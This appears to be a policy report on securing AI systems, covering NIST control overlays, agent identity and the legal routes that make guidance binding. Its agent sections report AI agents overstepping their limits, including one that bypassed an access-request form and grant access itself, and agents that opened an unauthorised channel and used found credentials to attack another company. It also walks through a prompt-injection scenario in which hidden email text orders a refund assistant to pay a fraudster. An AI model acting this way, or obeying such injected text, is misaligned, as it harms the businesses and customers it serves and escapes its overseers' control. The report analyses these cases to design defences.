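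An overlay does this tailoring once for a whole class of systems. NIST has already published one for industrial control systems, in SP 800-82. An overlay can add or remove controls, and it can change a control's statement, parameters, or discussion. For AU-04, an overlay could rewrite the statement to cover an AI model's prompts and outputs, set the parameter to at least a year, or note in the discussion that prompts take up far more space than login records. The first two changes would affect what an assessor checks, while the discussion note would only be advice.

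### NIST's overlay project

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five use cases for the project: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and AI developers. NIST has called the project COSIS since October 2026. In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) assigned the use cases to four volumes of an Internal Report, which follow an introductory volume.

| Planned volume | Subject | An example of what it would cover |
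|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | How to read and combine the other volumes |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A model that screens job applications |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Staff asking a language model to summarise documents |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Protecting a model's weights while building it |
| IR 8605D | Using one agent or several | An assistant that takes actions with little supervision |

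The appliance company would need at least two of these overlays. The image model that judges photographs of broken kettles is predictive AI, so it belongs in 8605A. The refund assistant is an agent, so the company would have to wait for 8605D, the last in the planned order. The generative AI volume wouldn't cover the assistant, which talks to customers, because *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) described that use case as covering an organisation's own staff.

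NIST first looks in SP 800-53 for controls that could prevent or limit each attack in its 2025 catalogue of adversarial machine learning. For model poisoning, Pillitteri and Vassilev's illustration lists 11 candidates, including least privilege, protection of stored data, integrity checks on software and supply chain controls. NIST then marks the controls in the moderate baseline, which it assumes the organisation has already put in place. Finally, it tailors the controls that need additions for AI. A baseline control can still appear in the overlay if NIST has AI-specific advice to add.

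The second step is less demanding than the one it replaced. In the version that Pillitteri and Vassilev presented in September 2025, each organisation would compare its controls with those it needed for AI and identify the risks that its existing controls did not address. The January outline instead assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. This makes the overlay shorter, but an organisation that never implemented that baseline could follow the overlay and still have large security gaps. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption was right and said it would revisit it.

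### Predictive maintenance, worked through

The outline has two use cases for predictive AI. One is screening job applicants' CVs, where the input comes from the public. The other is predictive maintenance, where a model analyses sensor data from an organisation's own equipment, predicts failures and issues work orders automatically. The organisation later updates the model with records of the maintenance that proved necessary. It may run the model itself or rent it from a cloud provider.

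At the laboratory with the cooling pumps, a contractor who wanted a pump to fail unnoticed could record worn bearings as being in good condition, so that the next version of the model learned to treat their vibration as normal. An intruder with the same aim could alter the sensor readings as they arrived. Somebody else might only want to copy the model, or learn from it which equipment was in poor condition.

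NIST's outline pairs RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, with targeted poisoning and with model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself. The current text of the control appears in *Risk Assessment* from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for agencies. It requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities at a frequency it defines, and again when somebody reports a new flaw that might affect them. The organisation must also fix genuine flaws within a time it sets. NIST's outline fills in the frequency by calling for scans when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on the organisation's assessment of risk. In the added discussion, NIST asks organisations to include machine-learning libraries and model files in their scanning.

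At the laboratory, a scan might find that a library on the training server has a known flaw that lets intruders run their own code. Fixing it would block one route to the model's weights. But the scan wouldn't find the contractor's false records, because an authorised person entered them in the normal way and they don't appear on any list of software flaws. RA-05 protects against some of the ways an attacker could poison a model, but it can't detect poisoned data.

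SC-07(10) is an enhancement of boundary protection, the control that governs traffic at the edges of a system. Its text in FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information, and to test for it at a frequency the organisation chooses. It isn't in the moderate baseline, and FedRAMP includes it only in Class D, the class with the most controls. In the outline, it addresses privacy attacks and model extraction.

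In an ordinary test, someone might try to email a file of dummy records out of the network to see whether anything stops it. The outline adds that information can also escape through normal use of the model. For example, a supplier allowed to request predictions could submit thousands of invented vibration readings and train an imitation on the answers. A firewall would have no reason to block these requests because each one would be authorised. NIST suggests that testers look for places where an attacker could feed data into the model that would make later extraction easier. It leaves the test frequency blank, advising that it may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

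The word "prevent" in the control is too strong for this kind of leak, because any useful prediction reveals something about the model that made it. The laboratory can limit the number of requests and measure how good an imitation a tester could build, but it can't eliminate the leak without switching the model off.

CM-04 (impact analyses) requires an organisation to examine the security and privacy effects of a change before making it. NIST's outline warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. It extends the analysis to machine-learning libraries, the data pipeline and the model's behaviour, and lists evasion as the attack for this control.

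Suppose the laboratory saves storage by keeping one average vibration reading per minute instead of one per second. The model's weights don't change, but the brief spikes that reveal a cracked bearing disappear into the average, and an intruder who wants to hide a fault has less to conceal. An engineer reading the change request would probably see nothing wrong. Running the model on old recordings from pumps that failed would expose the problem, but the outline's discussion of CM-04 does not recommend such a test or specify how much lost accuracy is acceptable.

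CM-04 is a loose match for evasion because an intruder can alter sensor readings when the laboratory has changed nothing, which leaves no change to analyse. Another control in the outline, SA-15(01) on quality metrics, would help more. Under that control, NIST advises organisations to use their metrics as benchmarks for resilience to known attacks and not to deploy a model that falls short. The laboratory could rerun those benchmarks whenever CM-04 calls for an analysis, but the outline doesn't connect the two controls.

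### What the outline changes

NIST worked through 11 controls as examples. Its summary table has columns for changes to the control requirement, organisation-defined parameters and discussion.

| Control | Already in the moderate baseline | What the outline changes |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Discussion |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Discussion |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Discussion |
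| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Parameter and discussion |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling | No | Discussion |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Discussion |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | No | Discussion |
| SC-05(03), detecting denial of service | No | Discussion |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | No | Discussion |
| SI-03(08), detecting unauthorised commands | No | Discussion |
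| SI-04(02), real-time monitoring tools | Yes | Discussion |

The detailed entries agree with the summary table. Five of the 11 controls are already in the moderate baseline. One control, RA-05, gets a new parameter value, and the other ten get only added discussion. No control requirement changes. Under the new value, the organisation still chooses the regular interval for RA-05, and nothing defines a "significant" change to a model. A laboratory that retrained its pump model every month could reasonably argue either way about whether each retraining was significant.

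The overlay's practical effect comes mostly from the controls it selects. An organisation with only the moderate baseline would have to add six controls, and an assessor could check each of them.

The count is also provisional, since NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it might include and describes that list as incomplete. Some candidates are obvious choices for AI, such as tracing where components came from (SR-04) and checking inputs (SI-10), but others are harder to explain, such as automatic voltage controls for power equipment.

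The assumption about the moderate baseline causes a problem in the maintenance case. NIST's baselines deliberately leave out some threats, including insider attacks, and NIST advises organisations that face those threats to add controls. The pump model learns only from the laboratory's own data, so the people best placed to poison it are the staff and contractors who write the maintenance records. The outline doesn't mention that a laboratory could fully implement the moderate baseline and still be badly prepared for the most likely poisoner.

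The assumption, like the priority ratings in the Cyber AI Profile, fits small firms poorly. NIST acknowledges that these firms may lack the staff and money to implement any baseline.

### Whether ordinary software controls are enough

NIST's project is based on the premise, stated in Pillitteri and Vassilev's presentation, that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". This would be convenient, because many organisations already use SP 800-53 and assessors already have procedures for checking its controls. When NIST announced the presentation, it told organisations that they "don't have to start from scratch".

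None of the 11 controls in the outline needed new wording, but this is weak evidence for the premise because NIST's method would tend to produce that result even if the premise were false. NIST began with attacks and looked for existing controls relevant to them, and a catalogue of more than a thousand entries will nearly always contain something relevant. RA-05, for example, is relevant to poisoning but doesn't stop the contractor. A fairer test would list which attacks remain possible after an organisation has implemented every matching control. The outline contains no such list, though NIST invited reviewers to point out gaps and propose new controls.

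Many existing controls carry over to AI systems. Least privilege works on a model much as it does on a person or a program. If the pump model's account can only raise work orders, a corrupted model can't shut the pumps down. The outline also suggests separate identities for training pipelines and monitoring agents. Configuration management needs a longer inventory, because the laboratory has to record its machine-learning libraries, model design and data pipeline as well as its servers. Logging carries over in part. Ordinary tools can store every prediction, but someone who understands the pumps has to decide which patterns look suspicious.

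Existing controls are hardest to adapt to learned behaviour. Redoubt Forge, a website about compliance, argues that evasion, poisoning and model extraction "do not map cleanly" to these controls because none of the attacks needs a conventional break-in. The site offers no data, but the example of the laboratory's contractor shows how the problem could arise.

SI-07(01), one of the controls that Pillitteri and Vassilev matched to model poisoning, covers integrity checks. If an intruder swapped the pump model's weights for a doctored file, a comparison with a trusted copy would catch it. But the contractor doesn't swap any files, and the laboratory itself retrains the model on the false records, approves the result and stores it as the new trusted copy, so every later check passes. Correcting a configuration setting won't remove the bad behaviour because no setting caused it, and there is no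 patch to install. The laboratory has to work out which records were false and retrain the model without them.

Some of the outline's advice also depends on the pump model's inputs being simple. For SI-03(08), NIST recommends checking incoming data for hidden system commands, much as programmers look for SQL injection. That is sensible for a vibration reading, because software can reject anything that isn't a number. A customer's email to the refund assistant can contain any text, so the same check could easily miss a prompt injection written as an ordinary sentence. NIST shouldn't copy this advice into the generative AI volume.

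Other NIST work is more cautious about reusing old methods. The August 2025 concept paper, as quoted by MeriTalk, called modern AI systems "predominantly software" but said they bring different security challenges. NIST's report on its incident-response workshop warned that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk. A 2026 draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, finds that the scale of AI work creates openings that traditional IT frameworks may not fully address, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The workshop report and the data centre draft are not about control overlays, so they are only indirect evidence against the premise.

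The best reply to the objection is that SP 800-53 never relied on every part of a system being free of faults. Employees, like models, are unpredictable and can be deceived, and these weaknesses cannot be patched. Organisations deal with this by limiting what each person can do, watching for unusual activity and planning for mistakes. The same approach works on a model. The laboratory could have technicians inspect every pump twice a year whatever the model predicts, which would limit the damage a poisoned model could do. NIST's further candidates for the overlay include fail-safe procedures (SI-17), and the catalogue already has an entry for differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individual records. NIST can amend the catalogue where it falls short. In August 2025, it added three controls and enhancements in a minor release.

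This reply works well for the pumps, because an inspection costs little compared with a failure and catches the model's errors whatever caused them. It works less well for the outline's other use case, screening job applicants. If an applicant hides text in a CV that raises its score, or a poisoned model marks down good candidates, the model's decision is itself the harm. The employer could have a person reread every CV, but then there would be little reason to use the model.

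The premise is therefore roughly right about which controls an organisation needs, but satisfying them is harder than it implies. "Analyse the impact of changes" is good advice for both a payroll program and a pump model. An engineer can often predict the effect of a change to the payroll program by reading it, but for the model, somebody has to run it on a well-chosen set of past cases and decide how much worse its results can acceptably get. That takes a different skill and is a continuing expense.

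That is a reason for NIST to change some control statements and parameters instead of putting almost everything specific to AI in the discussion, as the outline does. An overlay could require organisations to test a model on a fixed set of past cases before each update, under CM-04, or set a minimum frequency for the extraction tests in SC-07(10). NIST's guidance on overlays allows both. Specific tests go out of date, which worried participants in the Cyber AI Profile workshops, but an assessor can't easily fail an organisation for ignoring a discussion.

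### The timetable

NIST has missed its target dates twice. It first hoped to publish a draft of one use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published only the outline, and planned to release drafts of IR 8605 and 8605A by the fiscal third quarter, which ended on 30 June. It planned to release the remaining volumes during 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

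When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026 to announce the new name, the page still listed only the concept paper and the outline. No draft of either volume appears to have come out by early December. The delay may force NIST to redo some of the work, because the outline identifies attacks by their codes in the 2025 catalogue, which NIST is now replacing.

Until the overlays are finished, organisations can use the outline as a list of questions for their security staff. NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays, even once they are finished, although a contract could. The outline offers little beyond general good practice to a company whose main risk is an agent that spends money, and the volume for such companies comes last in a series that has no finished volumes yet.

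## Identity and authority for AI agents

The appliance company can't wait for NIST's overlay on agents, because its refund assistant already has access to money. If a chatbot follows an instruction hidden in an email, a person can read its bad answer and ignore it, but an agent that follows the instruction can send a payment. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* similarly says that people review what generative AI produces and decide how to use it, while agents carry out sequences of actions at machine speed.

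The company therefore has to decide what the assistant is allowed to do. Checking what it writes isn't enough, because "Your $90 refund is on its way" is polite and harmless as a sentence even if the customer wasn't owed $90.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

An identity is the record that lets a system tell one person or program from another, such as an account called "refund-assistant". Authentication checks that whoever presents an identity really holds it, usually with a password or digital key. Authorisation determines what that identity may do. For example, signing in authenticates a customer but doesn't authorise them to see anyone else's orders.

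Delegation means giving another party some of your authority. A company delegates to an AI assistant when it lets the assistant pay refunds. A good record of delegation shows investigators who acted and for whom ("refund-assistant, for customer 4417"). Under the principle of least privilege, the company should delegate only the authority the task needs.

Many organisations skip these steps. In August 2026, NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, described how people commonly share their passwords with agents. The agent then has all the person's access rights, and the log doesn't show which of them acted. Other organisations give agents permanent API keys, strings of characters that a program presents to use a service. A key doesn't prove who is holding it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file can use it.

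### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate rights on their behalf. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, explains the problem with an old example. Bob runs a service that compiles code. It takes the names of an input file and an output file, and it uses Bob's permissions. Alice may read Bob's log file but not change it. If she asks the service to compile her code and names the log as the output file, the service overwrites the log. The permission check passes because Bob has the right to write to that file, even though the request came from Alice.

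The refund assistant is in the same position when it reads a fraudster's email. The email contains a prompt injection requesting a refund, and the company has authorized the assistant to pay refunds.

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes its writer's test of an assistant that files requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself.

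### One email, four permission designs

Suppose the company sold 200 kettles last month at $90 each, and a fraudster bought one. The fraudster sends an email complaining that it leaks. The email also contains text, in white on a white background, telling the assistant to refund all 200 orders to a card that the fraudster controls. The email filter misses the text, the model treats it as an instruction, and the assistant requests 200 refunds from the payment system. How much the company loses now depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

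In the first design, the assistant uses the customer service team's shared account, which can refund any order to any card. The second gives the assistant its own account, which makes the log clearer, and limits each refund to $100. Every refund in this attack is for $90, so they all go through. The third adds a daily limit of $1,000.

In the fourth design, the assistant has no standing permission to pay refunds. The customer first signs in on the website. Software outside the model then checks that the order belongs to that customer and issues a permission for one refund. The permission expires after ten minutes and only allows a refund of up to the order's price, paid to the card used for the order. The payment system checks every request against that permission and rejects the other 199.

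| Permission design | Refunds paid | Loss from one email |
|---|---|---|
| Shared staff account | 200 | $18,000 |
| Own account, $100 limit per refund | 200 | $18,000 |
| Own account, $100 limit per refund and $1,000 per day | 11 | $990 |
| One permission for each signed-in customer's order | 1 | $90 |

The daily limit blocks genuine customers for the rest of the day, and the fraudster can send another email tomorrow. The fourth design has neither weakness, but it works only if the software takes the order number from the customer's account. If the software accepted any number the assistant supplied, the assistant could pass on the fraudster's list and the software would become a second confused deputy.

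The fourth design allows only one refund per order, so it would also have stopped the assistant that split a $160 refund into two payments of $80. It can't verify whether the kettle leaks, so the fraudster may still get $90, as a persuasive customer might from a human clerk. Limits on refunds also don't protect the customer records. The company has to restrict the assistant's order searches to the signed-in customer as well, or an attacker could use another hidden sentence to request 200 home addresses.

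Existing standards make much of this possible. According to Biometric Update, OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent act for a person while recording both identities, and Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission for one action on one resource. Where a person must confirm an action, the confirmation should require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint. Otherwise the agent could approve its own action, and the record wouldn't prove that a person had approved it.

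### The five-nation guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents, issued jointly with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) sorts the risks into five kinds and gives a scenario for each.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
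|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An intruder takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because it checks permissions only at start-up | A support agent relies on old permission decisions, and an intruder moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
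| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker steers it | An agent that installs software updates also deletes security logs, because a malicious insider asked it to "clean up" |
| Structural | Faults spread among connected agents and tools | A planning error overloads the system, and agents accept one another's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the logs are fragmented |

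The categories overlap. The agencies classify the deleted logs as a behaviour risk, but this is also a confused deputy problem, because the insider used the agent's permission to delete logs that they had no right to delete themselves. Better training might make the agent more likely to question the request, but removing its permission to delete logs would prevent the deletion even if it accepted the request.

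The agencies advise organisations to start agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks and widen their access and independence as experience grows. If an agent fails, the organisation should reduce its access. The appliance company might let the assistant draft refunds for a clerk to approve, then let it issue refunds of up to $25 without approval, and later up to $100.

However, a good record at one step is weaker evidence of safety at the next than it seems. Fraudsters have little reason to attack an assistant that can't pay anyone, so three months of drafting without incident would mostly show that it makes few accidental errors. The company should also have testers attack the assistant before each increase in its authority. The guidance recommends such testing, but not specifically at each step.

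It also advises, much more strictly, that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This is hard to reconcile with its advice to require human approval for an agent's high-stakes actions, because an organisation following the stricter advice would never let an agent attempt them. The closing pages suggest that the limit applies only until security practices and standards mature. Read strictly, it would rule out the refund assistant today, because customers' addresses are sensitive, even though a $90 refund is probably low-risk.

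### How the cyber agencies write and how NIST writes

The cyber agencies start with an attack or a failure and set out practices for dealing with it, with each set addressed mainly to developers, vendors or operators. On credentials, for example, the agencies advise operators to make an agent prove its identity again before every privileged action. Someone at the appliance company could show that advice to the firm that built the assistant and ask whether the assistant does this.

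NIST writes statements that many organisations can reuse. PR.AA-01 recommends only that an organisation manage identities and credentials, and a contract can cite the matching SP 800-53 controls by code. The agencies' recommendations have no codes. There are more than a hundred of them, in no order of priority, which is a serious drawback for a company with one person in charge of security.

The scenarios and the controls work best together. The scenarios help a company notice that its assistant could be a confused deputy, and the controls let the company show an auditor what steps it has taken. The agencies evidently agree, since they advise organisations to manage AI security within established frameworks and to align controls on agents with NIST's zero trust guidance.

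### NIST's ten tenets

NIST began its work on agent identity by seeking public input. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper released in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how existing identity standards might apply to agents. Some questions were basic, such as whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task. A harder question was how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need.

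Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said the concept paper drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and more favoured extensions. The paper limited the project to agents inside organisations, but NIST has since added agents that serve consumers.

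Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets with three co-authors on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they ask of an identity system:

- Each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and an investigator can trace it to whoever launched it.
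- Its access is minimal and temporary, and the organisation can revoke it.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A record of its actions reveals any tampering, and the agent can't alter it.

Organisations apply the tenets according to risk, considering what the agent can reach and where it works. No single tenet prevents the confused deputy problem. Biometric Update lists four measures that have to work together: delegation, least privilege, keeping policy separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, meaning the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. The fourth refund design uses all of them. The customer's sign-in establishes whom the assistant is acting for, software outside the model issues a permission covering one order, and the payment system applies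 a fixed rule.

### Why guardrails alone are insufficient

The tenets are based on NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". An agent with guardrails is less likely to make a bad request but still can, and authorisation determines what happens when it does.

If one hostile email in 100 gets past the assistant's guardrails, a fraudster who sends 100 can expect to steal about $18,000 under the shared account. Making the guardrails ten times better would cut the expected loss to about $1,800. With the old guardrails and the fourth permission design, a fraudster who bought one kettle could never get more than $90, however many emails they sent.

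But permissions alone are not enough either. A reader commenting on NIST's August post objected that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The objection is fair, as the undeserved $90 refund shows. For an agent that writes medical letters or screens job applicants, most of the harm could come from actions it is permitted to take. Those agents depend much more on guardrails and on people checking their work.

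### What current standards can't yet do

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The gaps are smallest inside one organisation, which can register its own agents and control the systems they use, and they grow when an agent deals with another company. Amazon recently blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from making purchases on its site, objecting that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta replied that the model never reads the stored passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, companies have not yet adopted a common protocol for establishing whose agent is acting in somebody else's system. The appliance company could face the same problem if a customer's agent signed in to claim a refund.

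Another gap is that an agent's abilities can change while its permissions stay the same. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* calls this "identity drift". Agents are also easy to copy and may exist for only seconds, so a register that staff update once a month would miss many of them.

Limits on one account also fail if an agent finds credentials for another. The same article describes an incident during cybersecurity evaluations in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have worked in isolation, set up an unauthorised channel between themselves. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using working credentials they had found. The fourth refund design would be little help if the assistant could read a file containing the finance director's password. NIST recommends credentials that expire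 quickly and tokens that work only for the program that received them, which would make any credentials an agent found much less useful.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence will next use the tenets to guide demonstrations in business and consumer settings. The project will end with a practice guide describing example systems that the center has built with commercial products. Until then, the center is inviting comments on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page.

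### The cost in usefulness

Strict permissions can remove much of the reason for using an agent. Part of an agent's value is handling requests that its designers didn't foresee, and narrow permissions block those requests. In the fourth design, for example, the assistant has to stop if a customer wants to exchange a kettle for a toaster and pay the difference, because it has no permission to do that. The checks also need software that works all the time. The vendor commentary *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* points out that when this software fails, the company must either halt the work or let actions through unchecked.

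Asking a person whenever the agent reaches a limit is a poor solution. If the assistant handles 100 refunds a day and needs approval to look up each order, pay the customer and send a confirmation, someone has to approve 300 requests a day. NIST warns that people in this position start approving everything, a habit attackers already exploit by flooding users with login prompts. If only refunds above $100 need approval, and there are five of those a day, the person has time to read each request.

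Permissions can be strict where mistakes would be serious and looser elsewhere. An assistant can answer questions about kettles without approval, and a programming agent can work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can't damage the real one. Some AI providers are also developing ways for a person to approve an agent's plan once, before it starts.

Limits may even make people more willing to use agents. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports an Okta survey in which 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI either make final decisions for them or handle routine tasks and less important choices. For most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. This is modest support, because Okta sells identity software and people may not act as they say they would in a survey.

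The reply is convincing for the refund assistant, whose work is predictable enough that the company can list nearly everything it needs to do. It is weaker for an agent with an open-ended job, such as running an office manager's inbox, where the useful actions and the dangerous ones are often the same. Forwarding a contract to a new address could be the assigned task or a theft. In their joint guidance, the six agencies accept the loss of usefulness in such cases and advise organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency for now.

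## How voluntary guidance becomes binding

The appliance company can ignore the six agencies' advice on AI agents, the Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays without breaking any law. Such documents become binding when someone with power over an organisation, such as Congress, the president, a customer, a judge or an insurer, requires it to follow them. The same NIST publication can therefore be optional for the appliance company and a legal duty for a defence contractor.

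### Six routes to binding force

| Route | Whom it binds | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whoever the law names | New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents |
| Presidential order or memorandum | Executive agencies | The June 2026 order gives agencies deadlines for setting up tests of AI models |
| Memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Federal agencies | M-25-21 sets requirements for how agencies govern their use of AI |
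| CISA Binding Operational Directive | Federal civilian agencies | The June order tells CISA to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian systems |
| Purchasing contract | The company that signs, and often its subcontractors | A 2025 defence law tells the Pentagon to put AI security terms in its contracts |
| Courts and insurers | Anyone who is sued or insured | A customer whose address the refund assistant leaked could cite NIST guidance as a measure of reasonable care |

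A president usually needs authority from Congress to bind a private company, so most executive orders apply only to federal agencies. Outsiders can't enforce these orders. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, includes the usual clause saying that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so the appliance company can't sue if an agency misses one of the order's deadlines.

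New York's law imposes the strictest duties in the table on private AI developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under it, according to Mondaq. California passed a similar law in September 2025. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws with a single national standard, so these duties may not last.

Contracts reach further into private business than any federal order. NIST's SP 800-171 sets requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' own computers, and a standard clause in Pentagon contracts makes them binding. A company that signs such a contract and neglects the requirements risks a fraud case. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 between the Justice Department and companies that had accepted these terms without investing enough to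 understand and meet them.

The least predictable route is through courts and insurers. In a negligence case, a court asks what a careful company would have done. A customer who sues can cite a published framework as the answer, although the court doesn't have to accept it. The Cyber AI Profile would be weak support for that argument for now, because it is still a draft. An insurer can ask about security practices before it sells a policy, and may refuse a claim if the answers were false. According to the law firm Goodwin, New York's financial regulator and the Securities and Exchange Commission have also signalled that companies should include AI in their plans for cybersecurity risk.

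### What the AI Action Plan recommended

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a list of things that the White House wants agencies to do. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces its text. Besides the centre for sharing threat information, its security recommendations include these:

- The Department of Homeland Security should advise companies on vulnerabilities specific to AI, and agencies should share the ones they already know about.
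- CISA should add AI to its incident-response playbooks, and agencies' security chiefs should have to consult their chief AI officers.
- The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST should write standards for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".
- The Director of National Intelligence should publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies.

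Most of this falls under Secure. The plan also encourages operators of power grids and hospitals to adopt AI-enabled defensive tools, but warns that using them exposes those AI systems to attack. It calls for systems in such settings to be secure by design and able to alert people to signs of data poisoning.

The plan sets no deadlines for these items and labels them all "recommended policy actions". NIST's workshop on AI incidents grew out of one of them, which suggests that agencies do act on such a list when they have the staff and an existing document to update.

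### The defence authorisation act

Congress used firmer language in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, legislators can use it to pass AI measures that might fail by themselves. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Two of the provisions deal directly with AI security.

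| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | The Pentagon's own AI systems | AI that contractors develop, deploy, store or host for the Pentagon |
| Requires | A department-wide security policy and a review of current practice | A security framework, followed by contract terms that enforce it |
| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026; report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 |

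AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) shows that Congress named the threats the policy must address, including model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and jailbreaks. NIST's staff have not settled whether a jailbreak is an attack on AI or a misuse of it, but for the Pentagon, the law treats it as a security threat.

Section 1513 is the clearest attempt so far to turn NIST's guidance into an AI security duty for private companies. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the section's security framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible, and the Pentagon must then change its contract rules so that contractors follow it. The framework covers source code, training data and model weights. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should offer protection similar to that of the government's classified networks. The Pentagon must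 also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

Section 1513 sets a deadline for the progress report but none for the framework, so the Pentagon could meet every deadline it sets without having written the framework.

The Pentagon has also stopped extending the programme that Congress expected it to build on. Section 1513 calls for the framework to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors meet the security terms they signed (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A second phase of CMMC would have required many contractors to pass an outside assessment from November 2026, but the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, suspended that requirement in July. Contracts can still require companies to assess themselves, and SP 800-171 still applies.

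SP 800-171 protects the confidentiality of information, so a contractor could comply with it fully while running a poisoned AI model. Until the Pentagon writes AI terms, its standard security clause does little to protect integrity. If it writes them while the suspension lasts, enforcement will depend mostly on contractors assessing themselves honestly and on the Justice Department catching those who don't.

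### The March 2026 cyber strategy

The *Cyber Strategy for America* has six pillars:

1. shaping adversaries' behaviour;
2. "common sense" regulation;
3. modernising and securing federal networks;
4. securing critical infrastructure;
5. staying ahead in critical and emerging technologies;
6. building a skilled workforce.

Goodwin reports that the strategy commits the government to securing the AI technology stack, including data centres, and to using AI agents in defensive and offensive operations. It also promises to reduce companies' compliance burdens. The strategy is high-level and imposes no requirements on them.

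In the same month, the administration published a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of proposals to Congress on subjects such as child protection, copyright, free speech and overriding state laws. It is separate from the AI security framework that ONCD had promised in February, though the two are easy to confuse. It encourages Congress to strengthen the national security agencies' ability to deal with risks from the most capable models, but it gives developers no security guidance.

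### Sorting the June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order responded to Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials that spring. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, hours before the planned signing, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026).

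Sorting its provisions into Secure, Defend and Thwart takes some judgement. The order doesn't use NIST's terms, and some provisions cover more than one.

| Provision | Deadline | Main area |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending classified, military and civilian government systems | 2 July | Thwart |
| Expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help states, rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities get access to security tools | 2 July | Defend |
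| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 2 July | Defend and Thwart |
| Look for grant money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection" | 2 July | Defend |
| Expand hiring of security specialists | 1 August | All three |
| Create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability | 1 August | Thwart |
| Design a voluntary way for developers to give the government early access to models | 1 August | Thwart, with an element of Secure |
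| Choose trusted partners who also get early access | 1 August | Defend |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None | Thwart |

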